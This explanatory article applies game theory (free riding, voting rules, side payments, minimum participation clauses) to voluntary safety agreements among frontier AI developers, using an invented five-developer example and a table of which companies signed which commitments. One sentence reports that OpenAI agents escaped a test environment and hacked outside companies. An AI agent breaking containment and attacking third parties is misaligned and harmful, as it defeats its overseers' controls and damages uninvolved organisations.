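# Collective agreements among AI developers on safety standards: voting, unanimity and free riding

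## Why developers who all want safety may not pay for it

In a collective agreement on AI safety, competing developers accept a common rule about how they build, test or release their models. The companies that matter most to such a rule are frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which train models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The theory behind such agreements comes mostly from the economics of public goods, and several older industries have tried similar agreements.

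In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). They described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. The Next Web, in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, quoted a former Microsoft executive as saying, "They could just stop." Which view is right depends on how much a developer gives up for safety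 and how much of the benefit it receives.

### Costs, benefits and exposure

A safety standard is a stated practice, such as outside testing or a delay before release. Following one takes money or time, or reduces the developer's sales. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists the main expenses: curating data, testing systems, studying their social effects and, in some cases, doing technical research to make sure a system is reliably safe. All of this takes staff time that could go to the next product. Testing also uses compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power that train and run AI models. Some standards directly reduce sales because the developer has to restrict a feature or drop a lucrative product.

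The harm a company suffers from delay is harder to estimate. A company that releases first can win customers who later find it inconvenient to switch, and it can secure scarce hardware and talent before its rivals do. When OpenAI's own agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked into outside companies, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause model training; rivals were under no obligation to wait. Askell and her co-authors acknowledge that the advantage of being first may be weak in AI, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and often overtake it. If so, delay does little harm and much of the problem disappears. Like most of the literature, their analysis assumes that being first is a significant advantage.

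A lower chance of an AI disaster is a public good, because nobody can exclude others from it and one company's benefit leaves no less for the rest. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues write in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that a company cannot capture all the benefits of safety, while the costs come out of its own profits.

Developers also differ in risk exposure, meaning how much each would itself lose from an AI disaster or serious incident. A large company with a famous name and assets that a court can seize has more to lose than a start-up that can shut down. Exposure also depends on a company's place in the supply chain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a model in which firms that build products on another company's AI bear all the safety-related losses and the AI's provider bears none, because responsibility is hard to pin on the provider. Such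 a provider cares about safety only as far as its customers will pay for it. Companies also disagree about the size of the danger, and a chief executive who thinks disaster unlikely will act as though his company's exposure were small. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed the July statement, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web.

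A company free rides when it benefits from the lower risk that others pay for without contributing. The typical free rider is an outsider, a company that never joined the agreement or has left it. A dissenter is a member that voted against a rule and lost, but must still follow the rule and pay the cost. Whether a reluctant company becomes an outsider or a dissenter depends on the voting rule and on any minimum participation clause.

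### Five developers and one standard

In an invented example, five developers, A to E, each decide whether to adopt the same safety standard. Adopting cuts the risk they all share by *w* points and costs the adopter *c*. Each point cut is worth *v* to a developer, whoever cuts it, so *v* measures that developer's exposure to the risk. A developer's gain is *v* times the total points cut, minus *c* if it adopts. Gains can be in any unit of money and are measured relative to nobody adopting.

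| Developer | *w* | *v* | *c* | Gain if it adopts alone | Gain if all five adopt | Gain if only A to D adopt | Gain if it leaves A to D and the other three stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0.8 | 40 | −16 | +40 | +32 | +48 |
| B | 25 | 0.8 | 35 | −15 | +45 | +37 | +52 |
| C | 20 | 0.6 | 30 | −18 | +30 | +24 | +42 |
| D | 15 | 0.3 | 25 | −20.5 | +5 | +2 | +22.5 |
| E | 10 | 0.1 | 20 | −19 | −10 | +9 (as outsider) | – |
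| All | 100 | 2.6 | 150 | | +110 | +104 | |

The larger developers reduce risk more because they train the more capable models. They also spend less per point of risk reduced, because they can spread the fixed cost of a testing team over a bigger budget.

No developer would adopt the standard alone. Adopting would cost A 40 and cut risk by 30 points, which A values at 0.8 each, so A would get back only 24. The other four would also lose by adopting alone. But each point of risk removed is worth 2.6 to the five developers together, and even E, whose cost per point is the highest, can remove a point for 2. The group therefore does best when everyone adopts, for a total gain of 110.

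Suppose A to D adopt and E stays out. All four members gain, though D only barely. But A would gain more by leaving. It would lose the 24 that its own effort was worth to it but save 40, ending with 48 instead of 32. B, C and D would also gain by leaving. For each developer, the gain from leaving (16 for A) equals the loss from adopting alone, because in this example cutting a point of risk is worth the same however many points others have already cut. Having more adopters therefore makes A better off but no more willing to adopt. If all four leave, each ends with zero.

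So the former Microsoft executive has a point in saying that A could stop. A would lose 16, and its four rivals would gain a total of 54.

E also wants less risk, but its exposure is so low that universal adoption would leave it 10 worse off than no agreement, and 19 worse off than staying out while the others adopt the standard. Its joining would still be worth 25 to the other four, which leaves room for a side payment, meaning money or another benefit that brings a party to accept a rule it would otherwise refuse.

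### When the outsider takes customers

In the example so far, E harms the others only by failing to cut risk. In a market, it would also take some of their customers, because it can release earlier and charge less while A to D wait for test results. A member's competitive loss is what it loses in this way.

Losing customers to E affects D's decision first, because D gains only 2 from the agreement of four. If D loses more than that to E, which is not bound by the agreement, it does better with no agreement. If D leaves, A, B and C still gain 20, 25 and 15, before subtracting what they lose to two unrestrained rivals. If C also leaves, A and B gain only 4 and 9, which a modest loss of sales would wipe out. An agreement among four therefore depends on its least committed member, and each departure gives the remaining members another unrestrained competitor. Competition also makes leaving more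 tempting, since a developer that leaves saves the cost of complying and wins customers from those that stayed.

### Olson on small groups

The economist Mancur Olson worked out the general theory behind examples like this one in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He attacked the assumption that people or firms with a common interest will act on it. He argued that members of a large group will not, even if they agree completely about the goal, because each gets a tiny share of whatever its own effort achieves and nobody notices if it does nothing. They will act only if they are coerced or offered a separate reward that only contributors receive.

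Small groups are less predictable. Olson calls a group "privileged" if some member's share of the group's gain is larger than the cost divided by that gain, because that member will provide the good even if it has to do so alone. A's adoption costs 40 and is worth 78 to the five developers, a ratio of 51 per cent, but A's share of the benefit is 31 per cent, so the group is not privileged. It would become privileged if A's exposure rose above 1.33 a point, and A would then bear the whole cost while B to E gained 30 points at no cost to themselves. Olson called this tendency the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

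Frontier AI probably belongs in Olson's intermediate class, where no member would provide the collective good alone but each member's contribution is big enough for the others to notice. Olson thought the outcome in such groups was indeterminate. If A believes the others will carry on without it, it leaves, because it gets 48 by leaving and 32 by staying. If A believes its departure will end the agreement, it stays, because it would get nothing by leaving. Much of the skill in drafting such agreements is in ensuring that a member's departure really would end them.

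Olson also distinguished "inclusive" from "exclusive" common goods, and AI safety has features of both. Lower risk is inclusive because a new adopter of a safety standard takes nothing from the others, so they welcome it. A cartel's high price is exclusive because each sale one firm makes at that price is a sale another firm cannot make. Exclusive goods usually require every firm in the market to take part, so any firm could become a hold-out, withholding its consent until the others pay for it. The more customers an outsider can take from developers that adopt a standard, the more their agreement resembles a cartel in this respect.

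The small number of frontier developers is somewhat reassuring. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) argues that a handful of labs can identify partners and observe violations, though each deal still takes effort to reach and verify. The sociologist Pamela Oliver questioned Olson's rule, pointing out that larger groups have more resources and more people who might contribute. Her point supports letting many AI companies join, provided that enough of them are like A rather than E.

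### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and her co-authors, all three then at OpenAI, asked what would make a developer more willing to cooperate, which for them means keeping up an acceptable level of safety investment while still competing on everything else. They start from a game between two companies and find five factors:

- high trust, or confidence that the other will cooperate;
- shared upside, a large gain when both cooperate;
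- low exposure, a small loss for a company that cooperates when the other does not (this is exposure to a rival's conduct, a separate matter from risk exposure);
- low advantage, a small gain from exploiting a cooperative rival;
- shared downside, a bad outcome for both when neither cooperates.

*Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (OpenAI, 2019) gives two examples from other industries. Makers of USB connectors gain little by departing from the standard, because a nonstandard connector would not fit most devices. Electronics firms had to give up lead solder to sell in the European Union, so a firm that kept using lead posed little threat to those that had switched.

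The five factors are not interchangeable, as the case of A and B alone shows. A gains 4 if both adopt, loses 16 if only A does, gains 20 if only B does, and gets nothing if neither does. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B adopting. Adopting is then worth 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 16, and refusing is worth 20*p*. Refusing is worth 16 more at every value of *p*, so A refuses even if it trusts B completely.

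If A also faces a penalty *f* for refusing while B adopts, A adopts when *f* × *p* is more than 16. With a penalty of 20, A must be more than 80 per cent sure that B will adopt, and with a penalty of 32, more than 50 per cent sure. Trust starts to matter once something has reduced the advantage of cheating. Askell and colleagues see this in older industries such as pharmaceuticals, where regulation, liability and customers' reactions have made unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them.

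### Sanctions on those who break a pledge

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) tests one possible source of the penalty in an evolutionary model, in which developers copy whichever strategies have earned the most. Pairs of developers race. In each round, a developer either plays safe, at a cost and at speed 1, or plays unsafe, at no cost and at a higher speed *s*. The winner takes a prize far larger than the earnings during the race, but an unsafe winner loses everything with probability *p*ᵣ.

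The result is three zones of risk. When the risk *p*ᵣ is below 1 − 1/*s*, racing is best for both the individual developer and the group. When it is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), developers choose safety on their own. Between the two, developers race even though the group would do better with safety. If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development (*s* = 1.5), this middle zone runs from a risk of 33 per cent to about 78 per cent.

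Punishing every unsafe developer helps in the middle zone, but if punishment slows its target a lot and the punisher only a little, it also suppresses racing at low risk, where racing is beneficial in the model. Han and colleagues therefore let the two developers pledge beforehand to act safely. The pledge holds only if both make it. If a developer then breaks it, either the other developer or an outside institution slows it down, while a developer that never pledged faces no penalty. In the lower part of the middle zone, the winning strategy is to pledge, keep the pledge and punish cheats. At low risk, developers that race without pledging win. When punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers pledge and race anyway.

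The result favours voluntary agreements that punish violators, but it rests on strong assumptions. The model covers only two developers at a time, and Han and colleagues leave pledges among larger groups to future work. Partners always see a violation and can slow the violator down, which no AI company can easily do to another; Han and colleagues suggest damage to reputation as a substitute. The most important assumption for A to E is that a disaster destroys only the winnings of the developer that took the risk. Nobody therefore benefits from another developer's safety measures, and free riding of the kind in the five-developer example does not arise. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which extends a related race game to more than two companies, also keeps the risk private.

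In Han and colleagues' model, refusers can be left unpunished partly because developers who are willing to pledge act unsafely when they compete with anyone who isn't. If A to D responded to E this way, they would raise the risk for all five.

### Uncertainty, repetition and the public

The five-developer example assumes, unrealistically, that every number is known and that risk points simply add up. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes instead that catastrophe strikes everyone once the least restrained developer crosses a threshold whose position nobody knows. A developer more cautious than its least restrained rival then gains no safety and only weakens itself in the contest. In equilibrium, all developers choose the same level of restraint, and the developer that values winning most determines which levels can last. Under that assumption, an agreement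 of A to D with E outside would not reduce the risk, and its members would still lose their 40, 35, 30 and 25. Polborn also finds, contrary to Olson's rule, that two rivals can be more reckless than many when the prize is small compared with the loss. Accidents and misuse of ordinary severity probably add up across developers, as in the example, but Polborn's assumption seems more realistic for the loss of control over a single very capable system.

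The example also assumes that the developers choose only once. If they deal with each other repeatedly, they can retaliate against a developer that leaves, which helps sustain the agreement. Suppose that one departure ends the agreement for good. By leaving, A would gain 16 in the first period and lose 32 in each later one, so it stays if it values the next period at least a third as much as the present one. D gains only 2 by staying, so it has to value the next period at least 91 per cent as much. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two profit-maximizing firms that can change speed at any moment, with a risk of disaster that appears once the leading firm's capability passes what safety research can handle. Two firms that are level both pause if they are not too far past that point, and otherwise they race. Repetition can therefore sustain restraint without a government, but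 only if the firms begin early enough. Very rapid progress would weaken this effect further because, as Askell and colleagues note, such a race is closer to a game played once.

Finally, *v* includes only the developers' own losses. Much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people who neither own the company nor buy from it, and a company cannot lose more than it has. Five developers might therefore sensibly reject a standard that the public badly needs. They might also agree on a standard that suits them but hurts their customers. A price war, for example, is also a collective action problem for sellers, and buyers benefit when sellers fail to solve it, as they often do.

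## Majority, unanimity and minimum participation compared

Developers who would never adopt a safety standard alone may still vote for a rule that makes all of them adopt it. The best-known example of this kind of choice comes from ice hockey. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) opens with a Newsweek report on players who went without helmets even after a stick injured the brain of one of them, Teddy Green. Many players thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One admitted that going without was foolish and said he did it because the others did, but if the league required helmets, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind". Another, Don Awrey, announced that he would start wearing one whatever anybody said, but he had not done so. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), players who vote in secret almost always favour a compulsory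 rule.

A compulsory rule removes the competitive disadvantage and can also change how people interpret the behaviour. Schelling remarks that someone who wears a helmet voluntarily may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the helmet his league requires. Similarly, investors may suspect that an AI company delaying a release on its own has fallen behind, but they have less reason to if every rival is waiting too.

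Hockey is an easy case, though, because Schelling gives all his players the same payoffs. A rule that helps one helps everyone, so it hardly matters whether a majority or the whole team has to approve it. A league can also keep an unwilling player off the ice. AI developers differ in size and exposure, and nobody can stop one of them from working outside an agreement. When members are unequal, the voting rule determines which standards pass and who bears the burden of meeting them.

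### Four votes to one

Suppose first that the five developers from the earlier example have all joined a body whose decisions they must follow. If all five adopt the safety standard, A gains 40, B 45, C 30 and D 5, while E loses 10. The standard passes by four votes to one under majority voting. E, the dissenter, must adopt it too, and the five together gain 110. The standard fails under unanimity because E votes no. The other four forgo a combined gain of 120, and E avoids a loss of 10.

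That comparison favours majority voting, but only because this particular standard is worth having. Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, ask which rule a member should want before it knows what proposals will come up. The harm a member expects from decisions that others take against its interests falls as the required number of votes rises. It reaches zero at unanimity, because a member with a veto will not consent to its own harm. But the time and effort of reaching a decision grow with the number who must agree. The best rule for that member minimises the sum of the expected harm and the time and effort of deciding.

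Decision-making costs rise most steeply as the number of members who must agree approaches unanimity. A group that needs only some of its members can replace anyone who asks too much. When it needs all of them, each member has what Buchanan and Tullock call a monopoly of an essential resource, its own consent, and can try to claim the entire benefit of the agreement. They count the bargains that fail as part of these costs.

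This power grows quickly. For example, D gains 5 from universal adoption but could still threaten to vote no unless the others pay it.

- If three votes are enough, A, B and C ignore D, which gets nothing.
- If the standard needs four votes, A, B and C must win over either D or E. E will vote yes for slightly more than 10, so D cannot get more than that.
- If the standard needs five votes, D can ask for as much as 105. A, B and C gain 115 between them, and they need 10 of it for E.

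The figure jumps from 10 to 105 because no other developer can substitute for D under unanimity. The other four can try the same thing. If each of the five insists on finishing 25 ahead, their claims total 125 when there is only 110 to share, and they reach no agreement. Even if they do agree, they may lose a lot through delay. If the standard is worth 110 a year, the group loses 55 by negotiating for half a year.

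Another chapter of the book, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, gives an example from town planning. Some towns let the owners of a fifth of the neighbouring property block a change in the use of a plot of land. The applicant therefore needs the consent of 80 per cent, which is far easier to get than 100 per cent because no single neighbour can hold out.

Unanimity can still be a rational choice. In the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock argue that if reaching a decision took almost no time or effort, a rational person would always want it to be unanimous. They also expect people to demand something close to unanimity where a decision could do them severe harm, and to prefer no collective action if they cannot have that protection. A small AI developer, for example, might accept majority voting on the format of test reports but refuse to join a body that could forbid its next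 release by the same majority. An agreement could therefore set a higher voting threshold for rules that stop a company from selling than for routine ones.

Buchanan and Tullock assume that a voter cannot tell which side of future votes it will be on. This assumption fits AI developers poorly, because D and E can guess that they will often be in the minority, and A and B can guess that they will not. The developers are therefore likely to disagree about the voting rule for the same reasons they disagree about the standard.

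### The price of a hold-out

The others can compensate E for consenting, since its loss of 10 is small compared with their gain. The amount depends mainly on what happens if the negotiations fail.

When nothing can go ahead without E, all five get zero unless they agree. E will accept any payment above 10. The other four gain 120 in total, so E can demand up to that amount. Splitting the net benefit evenly between E and the other four as a group would mean paying E 65, which leaves E 55 ahead.

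Suppose instead that A to D would adopt the standard without E. E could then free ride, so it needs a payment of at least 19, its cost of joining. The other four will pay at most 25, the value to them of E's joining: 8 to A, 8 to B, 6 to C and 3 to D. Splitting the difference of 6 evenly gives E a payment of 22.

The fallback weakens E because E now controls only its own contribution, not the whole agreement. But it also gives E a better alternative to joining, which raises the lowest payment E will accept from 10 to 19. A group that can act without its most reluctant company should therefore expect less extortion and more free riding. A to D are clearly better off with this exchange because they are sure of 95 if E refuses, whereas under unanimity they may have to hand over most of their gain or end up with nothing.

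A payment of 19 would cover nearly all of E's cost of 20. The simplest side payment might be to do E's testing for it, or to give it the tools and staff. This would prevent E from taking the money and skimping on the tests. But A, B, C and D have to divide the cost, and each would rather the others paid. If C and D both decline to contribute, A and B together value E's participation at 16, which is not enough.

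Each party also has reason to hide what the deal is worth to it. *The Costs of Decision-Making* treats this concealment as the main source of bargaining costs, since every party wants the largest possible share of the surplus. The margin here is small, so if E exaggerates its costs by 7, it appears to need 26 and the others reject a deal that would have helped everyone. Paying reluctant parties also tempts D, which gains from the agreement even without payment, to pretend that it does not.

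Buchanan and Tullock suggest reducing such haggling by trading in small steps. After two parties make a first exchange, they have less left to gain and so less to fight over in the next. Developers could likewise agree first to report incidents, then to share test results, and only later to delay releases. A hold-out would have less to exploit at each step. However, the group would have to negotiate again each time, and it would get the most valuable restrictions last.

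### How a majority can do harm

A majority vote doesn't take into account how much each developer gains or loses. Suppose the same five developers consider another rule, which would cut the shared risk by 20 points and cost A, B and C 5 each, D 60 and E 50. It might ban a way of releasing models that D and E have built their business on and the larger companies hardly use. The risk reduction is worth 16 to A, 16 to B, 12 to C, 6 to D and 2 to E. After costs, A and B each gain 11 and C gains 7, while D loses 54 and E loses 48. The rule passes three to two, even though the five developers together lose 73.

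Large developers might prefer votes weighted by size. If each developer gets one vote for every point by which it can cut the risk in the original example, A has 30 votes, B has 25, C has 20, D has 15 and E has 10. These weights would roughly follow computing capacity. A, B and C together then have 75 of the 100 votes, so the harmful rule passes even if it needs three quarters of the total. Requiring the consent of four of the five companies would stop it.

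| Voting rule | Original safety standard | Rule that loses 73 |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of the companies | Passes, 4 to 1 | Passes, 3 to 2 |
| Four of the five companies | Passes, 4 to 1 | Fails |
| More than half of the weighted votes | Passes, 90 to 10 | Passes, 75 to 25 |
| At least three quarters of the weighted votes | Passes, 90 to 10 | Passes, 75 to 25 |
| All companies | Fails unless E receives more than 10 | Fails |

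Whether a supermajority protects a particular minority therefore depends on whether it counts weighted votes or companies. Under a simple weighted majority, A and B can decide alone with their combined 55 votes. Requiring three quarters of the weight gives A a veto, because the other four companies have only 70 votes, but it does not protect D and E. Counting companies protects the small ones but could let four companies impose a ruinous cost on A. An agreement could require both, with approval from four companies holding at least three quarters of the weight. This would allow the good standard and block the harmful rule, but D could again sell its vote.

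With unanimity and easy side payments, the five developers would reach the better decision in both cases. The winners from the original standard can afford to compensate E for its loss of 10. The winners from the harmful rule gain only 29 between them, so they cannot cover the 102 that D and E would lose. Side payments could also correct the outcome under majority voting here, since D and E would willingly pay C more than 7 to change its vote. But if A, B and C expect dissenters to pay, they may start proposing harmful rules to collect the payments.

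The harm can be deliberate. A company can benefit from a rule because it hurts competitors, even if the company bears the same cost. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman named this strategy "raising rivals' costs" in 1983. Suppose a rule obliges every developer to employ a safety team that costs 10. A sells 100 units of its service and E sells 10, so the team adds 0.1 to A's cost per unit and 1 to E's. If E and other small companies have to charge more, and the market price rises by 0.3 as a result, A takes in 30 more on the same sales and E takes in 3 more. After paying for the team, A is 20 better off and E is 7 worse off. A gains this money from customers, through the higher price, even if the rule does not reduce risk.

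A's vote for a safety standard is therefore weak evidence of its motives. In the original example, A would vote yes out of concern for safety, but it might also vote yes because testing costs E more for each point of risk removed. A's willingness to help pay E's costs is better evidence. A developer that wants the lower risk gains from covering part of those costs, up to the 8 that E's adoption is worth to it, while one that wants E to struggle gains nothing from doing so.

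### Which agreements hold together

In all these votes, dissenters are assumed to stay. When members are free to leave, the voting rule matters less than whether they want to be members. Economists first worked out this problem for cartels. A cartel restricts its output to raise the price, and an outsider sells at the same high price without restricting its own output. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) proves that, when firms are identical, an outsider therefore always earns more than a member.

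Some members may still stay, because with a limited number of firms, one departure lowers the price noticeably, and the leaver has to sell at that lower price too. d'Aspremont and colleagues call a cartel internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. They show that at least one cartel meets both conditions. It can be found by starting with one firm and adding others as long as an outsider gains by joining. Each new member preferred joining to staying out, so it has no reason to leave, and the process stops at the latest when no outsiders remain.

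The stable cartel may, however, do little for its members. In the worked example, the stable cartel has three firms whenever the industry has four or more. In an industry of ten firms, those three would raise the price from 0.50 to about 0.51, whereas a cartel of all ten would raise it to 0.67.

The economist Scott Barrett applied the same test to environmental treaties, where one government cannot sue another to make it comply. In a worked example published by the FAO, the United Nations food agency, ten identical countries decide how much pollution to cut. Each country's benefit depends on the total cut, and its cost rises with the square of its own cut. Without a treaty, each country gains 3,800. With three members, each member gains 4,600 and each outsider 6,200. A fourth country stays out because joining would reduce its gain from 6,200 to 5,600. The ten countries together gain 57,200,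 compared with 38,000 without a treaty and 200,000 if all of them cooperated. The stable treaty therefore achieves about 12 per cent of the increase that full cooperation would bring.

The three members stay because if one left, the others would cut pollution less. This would be in their own interest, since each unit of effort is worth less to them when fewer members benefit. The punishment is therefore credible, but it is also mild, and in a large group the loss of one member barely changes what the rest do. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concludes from two models that such treaties can do little when many countries share the resource. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, finds that only a "small" group can sustain full cooperation, but that depending on the problem, three countries may be too many or two hundred may be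 few enough.

In the five-developer example, adoption is all or nothing, so members cannot respond to a departure by doing slightly less, but they can quit. Suppose each stays only while the agreement leaves it better off than no agreement. A and B alone would cut the risk by 55 points, and A would gain 4 and B would gain 9. If A left, B would lose 15 by continuing, so B would quit too and A would lose its gain. Both therefore stay. A and B are also what Schelling calls the smallest viable coalition, the smallest group that can gain from restraint while everyone else carries on as before.

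Agreements among more than two developers are unstable. C gains 15 if it joins A and B but 33 if it stays out, because A and B will continue without it. D would leave an agreement of four for the same reason. Only A and B, the two most exposed developers, end up following the standard, though all five benefit. Together the five gain 68 instead of the 110 available.

### Minimum participation clauses

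Many treaties enter into force only when a minimum number of countries have ratified them. In *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice ask why countries that are tempted to free ride would accept such a rule. One reason is that no country has to meet its obligations until enough others are bound by them too. The rule also means that if a country leaves and membership falls below the minimum, the agreement ends, so the country can't free ride on those that remain.

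For developers A to E, the minimum could be set in points of risk reduction. A developer's gain from joining then depends on whether the others can reach the minimum without it.

| Threshold | Who joins | A | B | C | D | E | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A and B | +4 | +9 | +33 | +16.5 | +5.5 | +68 |
| 75 points | A, B and C | +20 | +25 | +15 | +22.5 | +7.5 | +90 |
| 90 points | A, B, C and D | +32 | +37 | +24 | +2 | +9 | +104 |
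| 100 points | Nobody, unless E is paid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 90, the agreement ends if any of the four leaves, so D stays and gains 2 rather than nothing. With a threshold of 75, A, B and C are enough by themselves, so D leaves and gains 22.5, while C now has to stay. A threshold of 100 gives E a veto and brings back the difficulties of unanimity.

Developers that do not intend to join may still favor a high participation threshold. E does best with a threshold of 90, because the other four then cut the most risk without E having to contribute. Given a choice between 75 and 90, everyone except D would vote for 90.

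D's objection gives it bargaining power. If the agreement requires D's participation, D can demand a large part of the 93 that A, B and C would gain. If they can go ahead without D, they will pay at most 33 for it to join, and D will want at least 20.5. A high threshold therefore prevents free riding but allows the least committed member to hold out for a larger payment, while a low threshold limits that power but allows free riding.

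The best threshold depends on how well the drafters can predict whether D will join. They may have misjudged its costs or underestimated how many customers it is losing to E. A, B and C gain 93 between them with D and 60 without it. If a threshold of 90 means no agreement whenever D refuses, they should prefer it to 75 only if they are more than about 65 per cent sure that D will join. An exact threshold could also make the agreement lapse later without anyone cheating, if D went bankrupt or another company bought it and closed its laboratory. Drafters could allow for this by letting the remaining members replace a company that has stopped training models.

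### Whether members would carry out the threat

Suppose D leaves anyway and the agreement lapses. A, B and C could immediately sign a new one and gain 20, 25 and 15. If they refused, they would lose 60 in total to punish D. If D expects them to regroup, the clause does not deter it. D gives up a certain 2 by leaving but gets 22.5 if the others regroup, so it leaves if it thinks the chance of that is above about 9 per cent.

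The threat is much more credible against A. Without A, the other three would cut the risk by 60 points, which is worth less to D than D's costs. D would quit, C would then lose money and quit too, and B would not continue alone. The agreement would therefore collapse without A even if no clause required it. A clause is needed only to restrain members the others could continue without, and the threat is least credible against them.

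One reply is that the clause works best before the agreement starts. At that stage A, B and C can punish D by waiting, without having to destroy anything, and waiting takes very little effort for a company that has not yet changed its practices. D may still suspect that they will lower the threshold if it waits longer than they do, but lowering it requires a new negotiation among companies that disagree about who should bear the burden.

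A and B also have a reason to refuse to regroup. If they let D go, C can see that it would do better by leaving as well, and A and B might be left with gains of 4 and 9 instead of 32 and 37. It is therefore reasonable for them to lose some money now to be believed later. But D still has a reason to leave, because it would gain 16.5 from an agreement between A and B alone, far more than the 2 it gets by staying.

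Theorists disagree about how far ahead a member should look when deciding whether to leave. d'Aspremont and colleagues let a firm consider how its departure would change the price, but not whether other firms would follow it out. Firms that look further ahead can sustain larger cartels, since a member that expects a general collapse has more to lose by leaving. *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements* (Chander and Tulkens, 2006) describes two competing concepts of stability in the treaty literature. One is the cartel test. The other is what economists call the core, under which an agreement is stable if no group of members could do better by breaking away together. In one common version, the group must expect everyone else to stop cooperating once it leaves. Under that assumption, an agreement of all five can last with side payments, because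 E would expect nothing from staying out and would join for slightly more than 10. The assumption is realistic only if A to D would give up when E refused, and with 95 to gain they probably would not.

Barrett builds the objection about regrouping into one of his two models. In that model, countries deal with each other indefinitely and can use only punishments they would not want to renegotiate when the time came to impose them. Even so, agreements among many countries achieve little.

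Developers could instead use a penalty that does not harm the remaining members. If each member deposited money with a third party and lost it on leaving, a deposit of 21 would be enough to keep all four in, since D, the most tempted, gains 20.5 by leaving while the others stay. The agreement could then continue if D left, but D would have no reason to leave. A deposit cannot get D to join, however, if D thinks A, B and C will go ahead without D. A minimum participation clause does give a reluctant company a reason to join.

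### Coalition models for AI developers

Researchers have only begun to apply this theory to AI. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) described the literature on AI and collective action as new and noted that much of it concerned AI races. *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) comes closer to designing an agreement. In its model, companies and states with different amounts of compute and technical skill repeatedly choose whether to cooperate and how much to share. Auditors inspect some of them at random, and an audit catches a violator 80 per cent of the time.

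Young hopes to make membership valuable in itself. Members of his imagined consortium would pool their model weights (the trained numbers that make up an AI model). A member that broke the rules would automatically lose access within 72 hours, so nobody would have to decide to carry out a threat. Outsiders would benefit from the lower risk but wouldn't get the shared models. In the five-developer example, access worth more than 20.5 to each member would keep all five in, including E, without any threat to dissolve the agreement. Young also assumes that the benefits of sharing grow as more companies take part, so each new member would give the others more reason to stay.

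Both the proposal and the mathematics are open to doubt. A, the strongest developer, would probably give away more than it received. Pooling would also spread the most capable models more widely, which might itself raise the risk. Young only sketches the proof that cooperation can last. The proof relies on a theorem for games in which everyone sees every violation, but the auditors in his model miss one violator in five. Barrett calculates which groups of countries would stay together, but Young does not do this for developers.

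Young's consortium would divide its members by capability. Core members would have full voting rights and would need both substantial compute, for example a fifth of what the leading laboratories have, and models that reach 80 per cent of the best performance on standard tests. Associates would need to meet only one of these conditions and would have limited votes. Observers could monitor the work and take part in some of it. Young leaves open how to weight the votes of the different tiers. If D and E were associates and only core members voted on new rules, A, B and C could pass the rule that loses 73 even if the consortium required unanimity.

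## What AI developers have signed since 2023, and who refused

AI developers have no consortium that can bind its members by vote. Since 2023, each company has instead decided for itself whether to accept written commitments. A company that dislikes a text doesn't sign it, which leaves the company outside the agreement rather than a dissenting member of it. Drafters who want every important company to sign therefore have to write something that the most reluctant one will accept.

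The table shows how eight large developers responded to the five most important texts, counting companies that joined later. The entries for the EU code date from August 2025 and those for the Paris call from November 2026.

| Developer | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | White House Accord, 2026 | Paris call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
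| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Absent |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Signed | Absent | Signed |
| Amazon | Signed | Signed | Signed | Absent | Absent |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed | Absent |
| xAI | Absent | Signed | Safety chapter only | Signed | Absent |
| Mistral | Absent | Signed | Signed | Absent | Signed |

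Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed every document. The Seoul commitments are the only document that all eight companies signed, and they let each company set its own limits.

### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. They agreed to have their own staff and outside experts test new models for dangerous abilities before release, share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and encourage outsiders to report flaws. They also agreed to label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study the harm AI may do to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies signed that September, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere,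 and Apple followed in July 2024. xAI, which Elon Musk had announced days before the first signing, did not join.

The terms were easy to accept. Promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. The promises would last until laws on the same subjects came into force. Nobody was assigned to inspect the companies, and the text contained no penalty for breaking a promise.

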